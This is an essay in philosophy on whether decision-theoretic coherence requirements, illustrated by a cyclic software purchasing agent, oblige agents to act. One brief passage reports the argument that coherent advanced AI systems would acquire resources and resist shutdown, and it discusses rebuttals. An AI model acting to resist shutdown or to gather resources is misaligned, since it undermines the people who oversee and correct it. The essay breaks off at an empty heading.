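# Whether coherence requirements on preferences oblige artificial agents to act

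## Preferences, coherence and the question of obligation

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and preferences relate to each other and to its choices. Much of it concerns coherence requirements, which are conditions on how an agent's preferences must fit together, whatever they are about. A familiar one forbids preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A family of theorems shows that when an agent's preferences meet enough of these conditions, it can be described as maximising expected utility, a probability-weighted average of how much it values the possible results. Philosophers and, more recently, people who work on artificial intelligence disagree about whether these theorems put an agent under an obligation or only describe a consistent agent.

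For example, a software agent that rents computing time for a company might compare three suppliers' contracts, A, B and C. Between any two, it prefers the one that does better on at least two of speed, reliability and price.

| Contract | Speed | Reliability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | worst | middle |
| B | middle | best | worst |
| C | worst | middle | best |

Suppose an agent choosing between two options prefers the one that is better on more criteria. Option A beats B on speed and price, B beats C on speed and reliability, and C beats A on reliability and price. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Nobody programmed this cycle into the agent, and a sensible purchasing manager might make any one of the three comparisons. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of expected utility theory, mentions this kind of rule among several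 known sources of cyclic preferences. Majority voting is another.

The agent can choose between any two of the contracts, but when all three are available, for each contract there is another that it prefers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out, preferences like these give no guidance for a choice from the whole set. The agent could be given a different rule for choosing, such as one Gustafsson discusses, which rejects an option only if some rival beats it and also beats everything that it beats. This rule rejects none of the three contracts, so it gives little help to an agent that has to sign one. A trader who knew about the cycle could also charge the agent a fee, too small to change the price ranking, for swapping A for C, then C for B, then B for A, which would leave the agent with its original contract and less money.

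So something looks wrong. Must the agent do anything about it, and if so, what? Reversing any one of its three preferences would break the circle, but each reversal puts a different contract at the top, and coherence alone does not determine which one should be there.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

A preference is an agent's comparative evaluation of two things. "Contract A is fast" compares nothing, and "A is better than B" need not be anyone's attitude; "the agent prefers A to B" is both comparative and somebody's. Decision theorists usually start from a weak relation, X ≿ Y, which means that the agent prefers X at least as much as Y, and define the rest from it:

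- Strict preference, X ≻ Y, holds when X ≿ Y and not Y ≿ X. The agent strictly prefers contract A to the same contract with a $10 surcharge.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y, holds when X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X. The agent is indifferent between two copies of contract A that differ only in their reference numbers.
- A preferential gap, X ∥ Y, holds when neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X. Gustafsson's example is a person who cannot compare an apple with an orange, and so neither prefers one of them nor ranks them as equal.

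People easily mistake a gap for indifference, because in both cases the agent has no strict preference and may pick either option. Gustafsson imagines an agent whose preferences fit expected utility theory, then replaces every indifference with a gap. Unless some further principle distinguishes the two, he says, the new agent would be no easier to exploit than the old one, and the distinction would make no practical difference.

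The usual way to tell indifference from a gap is to change one option slightly. If one of the two identical contracts becomes a cent cheaper, an indifferent agent will prefer it. But someone who cannot compare the apple with the orange may still be unable to when a cent is added to the apple, even though they prefer the apple with the cent to the apple alone. Gustafsson calls a slight improvement a sweetening and a slight worsening a souring, and he treats insensitivity to at least some sourings as the mark of a gap. He acknowledges that this is partly a stipulation.

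### Lotteries and expected utility

In this literature, a lottery is an option that yields each of its possible outcomes with a given probability. The software agent faces one if a fourth supplier's machines run at full speed with probability 0.9 and at half speed otherwise. XpY is the lottery that yields X with probability p and Y with probability 1 − p. X and Y can themselves be lotteries, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one possible outcome.

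The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum, over its possible outcomes o, of each outcome's utility times its probability:

EU(L) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how an agent's preferences can determine its utilities. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok must also have a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam were assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have a utility of 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The utilities represent how this person ranks holidays and gambles on holidays. They do not measure pleasure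 or the merits of the destinations.

### The four axioms

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries that hold exactly when some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. Modern authors usually list four conditions, and the versions below are Gustafsson's.

Completeness requires that X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X for every pair of options. The person with the apple and the orange violates it, as does anyone with a preferential gap. No finite agent could store an opinion on every pair, but Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition to rank two things in a certain way if one were to compare them. A pocket calculator similarly does not store the sum of every pair of numbers but has a procedure that produces it on request. This answer does not cover cases where the agent makes the comparison and still cannot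 rank the options. For example, the *Preferences* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone may be unable to say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, however, completeness holds automatically, because an agent that faces two options has to end up with one of them.

Transitivity requires that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. In Gustafsson's example of a violation, a coffee drinker who cares only about taste cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, and so is indifferent within each pair. But three lumps taste noticeably sweeter than one, and the drinker prefers three. The software agent violates transitivity more flagrantly. It prefers A to B and B to C, so transitivity requires A ≿ C, but it strictly prefers C to A.

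Independence requires a preference between two prospects to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third prospect. If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose someone prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because the gamble might leave them with nothing. They also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now they might get nothing either way. Let X be the sure million, Y the one-in-two gamble, Z nothing, and p = 2/3. Then XpZ is a two-in-three chance of $1 million and YpZ is a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Since this person prefers X to Y, Independence requires them to prefer XpZ to YpZ, but they prefer YpZ.

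The better-known case of this kind is the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Gustafsson notes that this pair of preferences contradicts a stronger form of independence (X ≿ Y if and only if XpZ ≿ YpZ), but contradicts the form given above only when combined with a further preference between the parts of the lotteries that differ. Many people find nothing irrational in Allais's pattern, which is why independence remains contested.

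Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would accept no chance of death to get the second candy bar. The *Decision Theory* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this refusal may seem sensible, but replies that the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the small chance of being killed.

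The four axioms constrain only how preferences relate to one another, and none refers to an action. An agent that ranked every contract consistently but never rented a machine would satisfy all of them.

### Four claims about the cyclic agent

One can make four different claims about the agent whose preferences among contracts form a circle: that no utility function represents its preferences, that it is open to criticism for this, that it has a reason or an obligation to do something, or that a sufficiently capable agent will not have such preferences. People often confuse these claims, and almost every argument about coherence and obligation depends on which one its author means.

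No utility function can represent an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. This is undisputed, but by itself it implies nothing about what is better or worse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) counts cyclic preferences among the plausible examples of structural irrationality, which is a clash between an agent's attitudes rather than a bad response to its reasons. One can spot such a clash in an agent's ranking of contracts without knowing whether the company needs speed or ought to save money. An agent that consistently ranked the slowest, most expensive and least reliable contract first would be structurally rational, however bad it was at its job. Gustafsson's criticism is also structural, since he says in *Money-Pump Arguments*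 that his target is the structure of the preferences and not any single choice, and that he does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. On his view, whether an agent is rational should not depend on the situation it happens to be in, so it is irrelevant that a trader may never turn up to collect the fees.

The philosopher Larry Temkin rejects even the criticism. He holds that there is no reason why preferences should be transitive when different features matter in different pairings. The software agent is close to this case, since a different pair of criteria decides each of its comparisons. John Broome answers that the desirability of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with. If the company cares how a contract compares with a rival, the description of the contract should include that. Broome's reply has force against a person who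 claims to judge which contract is better overall, but less against a rule that only counts wins, because the rule never assigns any contract an overall desirability.

If the criticism stands, there is still the question of whether the agent has a reason to change. Niko Kolodny made this question famous in 2005 in the form "Why be rational?". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on structural rationality, one can fairly ask what reason anyone has to keep their attitudes coherent, though it would be pointless to ask what reason one has to do what one has most reason to do. The answer could be a hypothetical requirement, which applies only if the agent has a certain end, such as not wasting the company's money on swaps, or a categorical requirement, which applies whatever the agent's ends are. Either way, one would still have to say whether the agent is required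 to revise its preferences or to act on the ones it has, given that acting on all three is what sends it round the circle.

Predicting how an agent will behave is separate from deciding whether it deserves criticism or has an obligation to be coherent. An agent can deserve criticism and carry on as before, and it can be coherent without being obliged to be. Examples like the sugared coffee suggest that human preferences are sometimes cyclic, yet Gustafsson cites experimental evidence that people do not let others pump them for money indefinitely. He does not think this undermines the argument that cyclic preferences are irrational, since that argument does not predict how people with such preferences will behave.

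The question came up in work on AI because researchers used coherence results to argue that advanced systems must behave in certain ways, for instance that they will maximise expected utility and therefore tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown. This argument moves from how preferences can be represented to how systems will behave, and whether obligation plays any part in it depends on what would make a trained system coherent.

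## What representation theorems prove

A representation theorem connects two descriptions of the same agent: its preferences, and a set of numbers with a rule for combining them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

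L ≿ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries one can build from them. It treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities.

It is easy to show that preferences satisfy the axioms if they rank lotteries by expected utility. They are complete because, of any two numbers, one is at least as great as the other, and transitive because "at least as great as" is transitive. They satisfy independence because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, shrinks the difference between their expected utilities but never reverses it. They satisfy continuity because, if Y's expected utility is lower than X's and higher than Z's, a mixture of X and Z has a higher expected utility than Y when it contains enough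 X, and a lower one when it contains enough Z.

Deriving the utility function from the axioms is harder, because the only thing to construct it from is the agent's preferences.

### Building the utility function

The construction has four steps.

1. Pick a best outcome A and a worst outcome C, and assign them utilities of 1 and 0. (If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, give them all the same number and stop.)
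2. Compare lotteries that can yield only A or C. By independence, the agent prefers whichever gives the higher chance of A.
3. For every other outcome B, find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with chance p of A and otherwise C. The axioms guarantee that there is exactly one such p. Let u(B) = p.
4. Take any lottery and replace each of its prizes with the gamble on A and C that the agent ranks equal to it. The axioms ensure that the agent is indifferent to the replacement. What remains is a single gamble on A and C, and its chance of A is Σ p(o) · u(o), the expected utility of the original lottery.

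So on this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in a gamble the agent likes equally well. By step 2, the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Suppose the software agent that rents computing time stops counting wins and ranks the contracts consistently, with A best and C worst. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C, so u(B) = 0.7. An even lottery between A and C has an expected utility of 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.7, so the agent prefers B to the even lottery.

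The same conclusion follows from the agent's other preferences and the axioms, without any utilities. The 0.7 lottery and the even lottery both give at least a 0.5 chance of A and at least a 0.3 chance of C. The remaining 0.2 goes to A in the 0.7 lottery and to C in the even one. The agent prefers A to C, so by independence it prefers the 0.7 lottery to the even one. It is indifferent between B and the 0.7 lottery, so by transitivity it prefers B to the even lottery.

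The choice of 0 and 1 in the earlier holiday example was arbitrary. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does a · u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function represents them through expected utility. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this with temperature, where both the unit and the zero point are conventional, unlike length, where only the unit is. Since the zero point is conventional, it makes no sense to say that the agent wants B seven tenths as much as A. The numbers also don't measure how much the agent cares overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can have identical utilities for three holidays even if one regards the best of them as a dream come true and the other regards it as the best of a bad lot.

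### Which comes first, utility or preference

In expected utility theory as R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa presented it in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, the preferences come first, and B gets a higher utility than the even lottery because the agent prefers it. Explaining the preference by the higher utility would therefore be circular. Luce and Raiffa warned against this mistake, but according to *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2006), students who meet the theory for the first time are inclined to read it this way, as explaining preferences for lotteries by preferences for outcomes.

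Economists once explained preferences by assuming that people seek pleasure and prefer X to Y just when X yields more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the move away from this view partly to Vilfredo Pareto, who objected in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. Schwarz reports in *Three kinds of preference* that economists today usually take preference as the more basic notion and treat the expected utility formula as an implicit definition of utility.

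Not everyone accepts this. Desires seem to vary in strength, and their strength seems to explain what people do. The textbook chapter *Preference* gives the example of someone who got out of bed because their sense of duty was stronger than their desire to stay there. If utility measured such strengths, it could explain preferences after all.

But the theorem does not establish that utility measures the strength of the agent's desires. Suppose the software agent's desires have strengths of 10 for A, about 5 for B and 1 for C. The even lottery between A and C has an average strength of 5.5, so an agent that maximised average strength would prefer it to B. This agent instead ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of the strengths, which is about 3.2 for the even lottery, so it prefers B. Its preferences still satisfy all four axioms, because taking logarithms turns a geometric mean into an ordinary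 average. The theorem assigns it the same utilities as before, 1, 0.7 and 0. The agent is an as-if maximiser of expected utility, although it computes geometric means and the utilities do not match the strengths of its desires.

A planning program might store the numbers 1, 0.7 and 0, multiply them by probabilities and pick the option with the highest total. The numbers would then help cause its choice. We would have to inspect the program to learn this, because a program that used the geometric mean would make the same choices.

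### Theorems without given probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries with given probabilities. In 1954 Leonard Savage instead derived an agent's probabilities, along with its utilities, from its preferences over acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If the agent would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, for example, it presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage proved that when the preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, represents them as maximising expected utility. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* cautions, however, that theorems of this kind do not guarantee that the probability function measures the agent's confidence.

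Savage's theorem also requires preferences over some very strange acts. One of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples is an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Some of his axioms are included to make the mathematics work. Fishburn's *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of such theories up to 1980, distinguishes axioms of this kind as structural. One of Savage's structural axioms requires only that the agent is not indifferent between all acts. An agent that cared about nothing would violate it, but it is hard to see what the agent would be doing wrong.

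Richard Jeffrey's theory, whose representation theorem Ethan Bolker proved, replaces acts, states and outcomes with propositions, which have both probabilities and desirabilities. It can therefore handle cases where the agent's act affects how likely a state is, and it doesn't require preferences over impossible combinations, such as a wet stroll on a dry day. However, preferences generally no longer determine a single probability function.

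The complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, concerns policies for choosing actions based on observations. In the simplest case, with finitely many states and actions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states. If one policy scores 4 in heavy traffic and 6 in light traffic, and another scores 3 and 5, no probabilities for heavy and light traffic will make the second one best. Unlike the other theorems, this one refers to dominated strategies. But it starts from a score for every action in every state, so it assumes complete and transitive preferences over those results and cannot be used to argue for them.

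### What an obligation would need

None of these theorems contains an "ought". In a survey of utility theory, Peter Fishburn gives transitivity as an example of an assumption. His example of a theorem is that one can assign numbers to options in the same order as the preferences. Both describe an agent's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's premises also describe preferences, and their conclusion is that a certain function exists. If a software agent violates transitivity, it follows that it has no such function, but the theorem leaves open whether it ought to have one.

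Many theorists treat the axioms as requirements of rationality. Sugden (1991), for instance, discusses expected utility theory as a theory of how rational agents ought to choose. But combined with the theorem, the premise that agents ought to satisfy the axioms implies only that agents ought to have preferences that some utility function represents. The theorem adds no further obligation, so an agent that ranks contract C first can comply just as well as one that ranks A first.

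There are several candidates for the missing premise, and they lead to different obligations:

- Rationality requires coherent preferences of every agent, whatever its ends are.
- An agent ought to take the means to its ends, and incoherent preferences frustrate them, for example by exposing the agent to a sure loss.
- An agent ought to choose what it prefers. The axioms do not refer to actions, so *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has to assume separately that the agent always chooses a most preferred option.
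- An agent has to be coherent to some degree in order to have preferences at all. This is a claim about what preferences are, so it would still need an argument that agents ought to have them.

### Does every agent satisfy the axioms already?

Even if agents ought to satisfy the axioms, this might require nothing of them, because the theorem doesn't limit how finely one may describe an outcome.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point against the argument that coherence makes advanced AI systems pursue goals in a dangerous way. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) retells his example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. If its utility function assigns 1 to whatever it does in each situation, where a situation includes the entire history of the world so far, and 0 to anything else, then the creature maximises expected utility.

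A utility function can also represent an agent whose trades look cyclic. An agent might swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Its preferences seem circular, but it may prefer a banana at noon to an apple at noon, a carrot at one o'clock to a banana at one o'clock, and an apple at two o'clock to a carrot at two o'clock. These preferences concern six different options, so they don't form a cycle.

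Redescribing outcomes is sometimes legitimate. Grace mentions people who pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly back. They end up at home with less money, but the airline has not exploited them, because they wanted to see Paris and come home. Someone with Allais's preferences could similarly say that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than winning nothing when both options were risky. If those are two different outcomes, the preferences need not violate independence.

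If any redescription is allowed, no behaviour can violate the axioms. An agent's behaviour could then never show that it had failed to meet an obligation to satisfy them.

Grace replies that behaviour is not coherent just because an observer can interpret it that way. On her view, coherence constrains an agent's behaviour in combination with the preferences and beliefs it actually has. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes. The program may just like agreeing to things, in which case its behaviour is coherent. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it is incoherent, even if an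 observer could describe its purchases as coherent.

She defends the idea that preferences lie behind behaviour with an example of two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. The other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will give way. The couples behave the same way, but only the second is in conflict. An artificial agent might likewise contain conflicting mechanisms even when its behaviour gives no sign of them.

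This is a good reply to the example of the twitching creature, as long as the agent has something inside it that counts as a preference. Grace admits that it is not obvious what that would be, and that coherence arguments do not obviously apply to a creature that has only a tendency to behave in certain ways. She also leaves open whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. So even if she is right that the creature can be incoherent, she has not shown that it is obliged to change.

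### Differences that may not matter

Grace's reply leaves a difficulty, because real, internal preferences can also be about finely described outcomes. The software agent with the cyclic ranking might treat "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes. Its three preferences would then concern six items, as the fruit and vegetable preferences did, and would not violate transitivity.

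John Broome took up this problem in "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" (1993). He criticized the view, in the tradition of David Hume, that no single preference is irrational and that rationality requires only that preferences be consistent with one another. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. Maurice denies that he is inconsistent. He says that staying at home after turning down Rome is not cowardly, so it is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains.

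If Maurice may always draw such distinctions, transitivity rules nothing out. Broome argued that it rules something out only if some differences between outcomes are irrational to care about. He proposed to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one of them to the other. Whether Maurice passes this test depends on whether cowardice is a good enough reason. The agent that prefers a carrot to a banana only at one o'clock presumably fails it. But under this test some individual preferences are irrational, which the Humean denied. Broome concluded that the moderate position collapses, because the demand for consistency is empty unless reason restricts what one may prefer.

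A Humean can try to avoid this problem by counting two outcomes as the same whenever the agent is in fact indifferent between them, without asking whether it ought to be. If the software agent does not care which contract it turned down, its preferences are cyclic and it has broken the rule by its own standards. This fits Grace's view that coherence depends on what the agent actually wants. It also means that the agent could become coherent by starting to care which contract it turned down, without changing any of its three choices.

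This escape has another problem. Nobody can offer the agent a choice between "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C", because each option's alternative would then be the other option, rather than B or C. The agent's choices therefore cannot directly show whether it is indifferent between them. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, there may be no fact about whether it is indifferent.

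## Having a preference and acting on it

Suppose the software agent that rents computing time stores a ranking that satisfies all four axioms and gives contracts A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. It consults the ranking before every purchase and reports it accurately when its owner asks, but it always signs the available option it ranks lowest. Given a choice between A and C, it signs C. Given a choice between B and an even lottery between A and C, it takes the lottery, although B has the higher expected utility. It is never mistaken about which contracts are available.

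Nothing is wrong with the agent's ranking, so if the agent has failed at something, it has failed to act on its preferences. Whether that kind of failure is possible depends on what a preference is.

### Preference as a disposition to choose

On one reading, preferring A to C means being disposed to choose A when both are available. It is then a mistake to say that the agent prefers A. On that reading, it likes C best, whatever numbers it stores, because it signs C rather than B and B rather than A.

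These preferences are just as coherent as the stored ranking. Subtracting each stored utility from 1 gives A 0, B 0.3 and C 1. The even lottery still has an expected utility of 0.5, which is now higher than B's, and the agent takes it. The new scale reverses the old order, so the agent is a perfect as-if maximiser. Telling it to act on its preferences would be pointless, because it already does. A hardware fault might make a single purchase go against its disposition, but its regular practice cannot go against it.

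Economists developed a version of this reading as revealed preference theory. According to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on how economists model choice, Paul Samuelson wanted to remove subjective preferences from the theory of consumer choice because the empiricism of the 1930s had made them suspect. He replaced them with a consistency condition on choices, the weak axiom of revealed preference. In the chapter's version, if someone ever picks x when y is available, then they sometimes pick x from every set that contains both and from which they sometimes pick y.

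If an agent's choices satisfy this condition, they define a ranking in which x ranks at least as high as y if the agent picks x from some set that contains y. The ranking is complete because the agent has to pick something from each pair. It is also transitive. Suppose x ranks at least as high as y, y ranks at least as high as z, and the agent chooses from all three. If it picks z, it must also pick y, and if it picks y, it must also pick x. Since it has to pick something, it always picks x, so x ranks at least as high as z.

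On this reading, the axioms do apply to behaviour, since an agent disposed to sign A over B, B over C, and C over A has an incoherent pattern of choices. But they give the agent little guidance. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reports his objection that the theory then has too little normative force, because it cannot restrict choice in novel situations. If a new supplier appears and the agent signs with it, signing gives the agent a new preference.

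### Can choices be inconsistent by themselves?

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one. She picks nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. This violates the weak axiom, even though there is nothing wrong with how she chooses.

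The software agent could violate the axiom in a similar way. Suppose its owner does not want to depend on the supplier that everyone else uses, and so tells it always to sign the second-best contract available. It signs B when all three contracts are available, but C when only B and C are. Someone who saw only the signatures would find them inconsistent, even though the agent followed its instruction every time.

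Bossert and Suzumura accept Sen's point but try to preserve the standard theory. They list the options that a norm forbids in each situation. Relative to that list, an agent's choices are rational if some preference relation ranks each chosen option at least as high as every other permitted option. If the list forbids the top contract each time, the second-best agent's choices fit the ranking A, B, C.

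We can treat an agent's choices as rational given a list of options that its norms forbid, but this approach places almost no restrictions on the list. If the list forbids everything the agent does not pick, any behaviour counts as rational. To avoid this, we need to know which norms the agent actually follows, and we cannot determine that from its choices alone. Sen's *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* includes the independence axiom among the conditions that raise this problem, so the problem also affects expected utility theory.

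### Preference as a mental state

On the other main reading, a preference is a state of mind, such as an overall judgement or desire, that combines with beliefs to cause choices. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* argues that economists rely on this notion whatever they say about revealed preference. In one of its examples, Romeo would rather elope with Juliet than die, but he takes poison because he wrongly believes she is dead. Eloping was in fact possible, so if choice defined preference, we would have to say that he preferred death. The software agent would be similarly wrong about its options if its list of suppliers wrongly showed A as sold out.

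The chapter argues against defining preferences by what people would choose if they faced a given choice, because hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than preferences and cannot be predicted without knowing what the person believes. Economists also need preferences between things that nobody can choose between. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy cannot choose whether Elizabeth accepts his proposal, but predicting whether he will propose requires knowing how he ranks acceptance and refusal.

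If preferences are mental states, the agent that signs C may really prefer A, and it violates none of the axioms. To criticise it, we need a separate choice rule:

*Choose nothing to which you prefer an available option.*

Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, gives a version of the link between preference and choice that applies to the options an agent believes to be available, which excuses Romeo. He points out that the step from rational preference to rational choice depends on this link. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* also counts the link as an assumption beyond the axioms. It notes that Andreu Mas-Colell and his co-authors, whose statement of the axioms it quotes, never state the link explicitly.

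The rule allows an agent with a preferential gap between two options to take either. But an agent with cyclic preferences over A, B and C cannot obey the rule when all three are available. If an agent has finitely many options and no cycles of strict preference, the rule always permits at least one option. Coherence therefore makes it possible to obey the rule, but the obligation to act comes from the rule.

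The rule may also have exceptions. The same chapter mentions Herbert Simon's argument that people with limited time and information may do well to use shortcuts, even though these sometimes lead them to worse options. It can also be rational to stick to a plan when changing course looks better, for instance because other people rely on the plan. Neither exception applies to an agent that has already compared A with C, has made no promises, and signs C anyway.

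Even on this reading, the rule becomes trivial if we define an agent's preferences to include everything that influences its choices apart from its beliefs and constraints. As the chapter observes, only random errors would then break the rule. Whatever makes the software agent sign the bottom contract would count as one of its preferences, so there would again be no gap between what it prefers and what it does. Anyone who claims that agents are obliged to act on their preferences therefore needs to define preferences more narrowly, as mental states that other influences on behaviour can override.

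### Which mental state?

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, observes that decision theory has plenty of theorems but no agreed interpretation, and that "utility" and "preference" have no single clear meaning. What they should mean depends on the theory's purpose. Someone predicting the behaviour of corporations might use "utility" to mean profit, which would make decision theory an empirical theory. Dreier asks what "utility" could mean in a theory of practical rationality. He hopes there is a good answer, because he finds the Humean view of practical reason attractive and thinks decision theory must play a large part in it.

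A definition of "preferring" can make the axioms true and still make it absurd to require agents to choose what they prefer. Wedgwood imagines defining "preferring" A to B as expecting more money from A. Such preferences are automatically transitive, but an agent that always acted on them would pay any price for a ticket that pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected payout (1/2 · 2, 1/4 · 4, 1/8 · 8, ...), so the total is infinite. The agent would also never pay more for insurance than it expected to get back.

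The philosopher Richard Bradley takes preferences to be all-things-considered judgements about which of two prospects is more desirable. He holds that only such mental states, not choices, can meet or violate consistency conditions. He also treats preferences as the only attitudes that directly constrain choice. An agent may be wrong about what is valuable, but when it has to decide, the best it can do is act consistently with its judgements. On this view, if the software agent's ranking expresses its judgements, signing C is a clear failure.

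One objection is that other attitudes constrain choice too. Someone who expects rain and cares about getting wet might decide whether to take an umbrella without considering the rain. They could act as they judged best and still be irrational. An overall judgement is also supposed to sum up an agent's reasons, not add to them. Suppose the software agent rates every contract for speed, reliability and price, but a mistake in combining the ratings puts the contract that is worst on all three at the top. Ranking that contract first gives the agent no reason to sign it, and the agent ought to sign a lower-ranked one.

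A defender of the choice rule could reply that an agent prefers whatever its own reasons support, whether or not it has worked out what that is. The rule then gives the right answer in the case of the badly combined ratings. However, the stored ranking would be only a fallible record of the agent's preferences, and an agent that departed from it might be doing the right thing.

Wedgwood is more sceptical. He criticises the neo-Humean view that rational choices maximise expected utility, where utility measures the agent's own preferences. He first argues that preferences cannot be mere dispositions to have certain attitudes, because rationality requires less coherence among dispositions than among actual attitudes. Someone could be disposed to have 0.7 confidence in a claim and also disposed to have 0.4 confidence in its negation without being clearly irrational, as long as they never had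 both at once. He then considers three kinds of attitude that preferences might be.

- If preferences are likings, they need not form a consistent ranking. One can like a person's company because they are witty and dislike it because they are callous, and there is nothing irrational in this.
- If preferences are conditional choices (to take A over B if one takes either), they can change with the options available. Someone may find careers in the army and the church equally eligible. When a second army post with $500 more pay becomes available, they rule out the first one but not the church. They now "prefer" the church to the first army post, which they did not before, and no fixed utilities can represent both facts.
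- If preferences are beliefs about which option is better, the choice rule can give bad advice. Suppose an agent is 51% confident that A is better than B by 1 unit, and 49% confident that B is better by 100. It thinks A is probably better, but it should choose B.

The last problem goes away if preferring A to B means expecting more goodness from A than from B. Such preferences satisfy the coherence axioms, provided the agent's degrees of belief are coherent. But Wedgwood argues that expected goodness then guides the choice, and that preference and utility are redundant.

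Wedgwood's argument against treating preferences as likings seems weaker to me than his others, since a Humean can say that a preference is what remains after conflicting desires have been weighed. He answers that a state resulting from weighing everything up is closer to a choice or a judgement than to a desire.

### Stated and revealed preferences

An agent's stated preferences are those it reports, for instance when asked which contract it would rather have, and its revealed preferences are those an observer infers from its choices. The software agent states a preference for A and reveals one for C. If preferences are dispositions to choose, the revealed preferences are the agent's actual preferences, and its statements are at best predictions of what it will choose. If preferences are mental states, both statements and choices are evidence of them, and either can mislead.

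According to Buchak, Bermúdez objects to counting something as a preference only when an agent's statement and choice agree, because this leads to a regress. When the two disagree, the agent has to decide which to endorse, and to do that it must already have a considered preference between them.

People's statements about their preferences can also conflict with each other. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes an experiment in which college students compared two job offers, one with a salary of $31,500 and 15 vacation days, the other with $36,500 and 5 days. Most of them chose the second. When later asked what salary would make a job with 5 vacation days exactly as good as the first offer, most gave a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first offer.

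Researchers have replicated such reversals in many settings, and Kim takes them to show that people often construct preferences for the problem at hand instead of consulting a fixed set. He concludes that the basic demand for coherence applies within a single decision problem. If he is right, an artificial agent that praises A when questioned and signs C when buying might have a different preference in each situation, rather than one preference that it ignores when buying. This possibility also makes it harder to measure what language models prefer.

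### What an obligation to act requires

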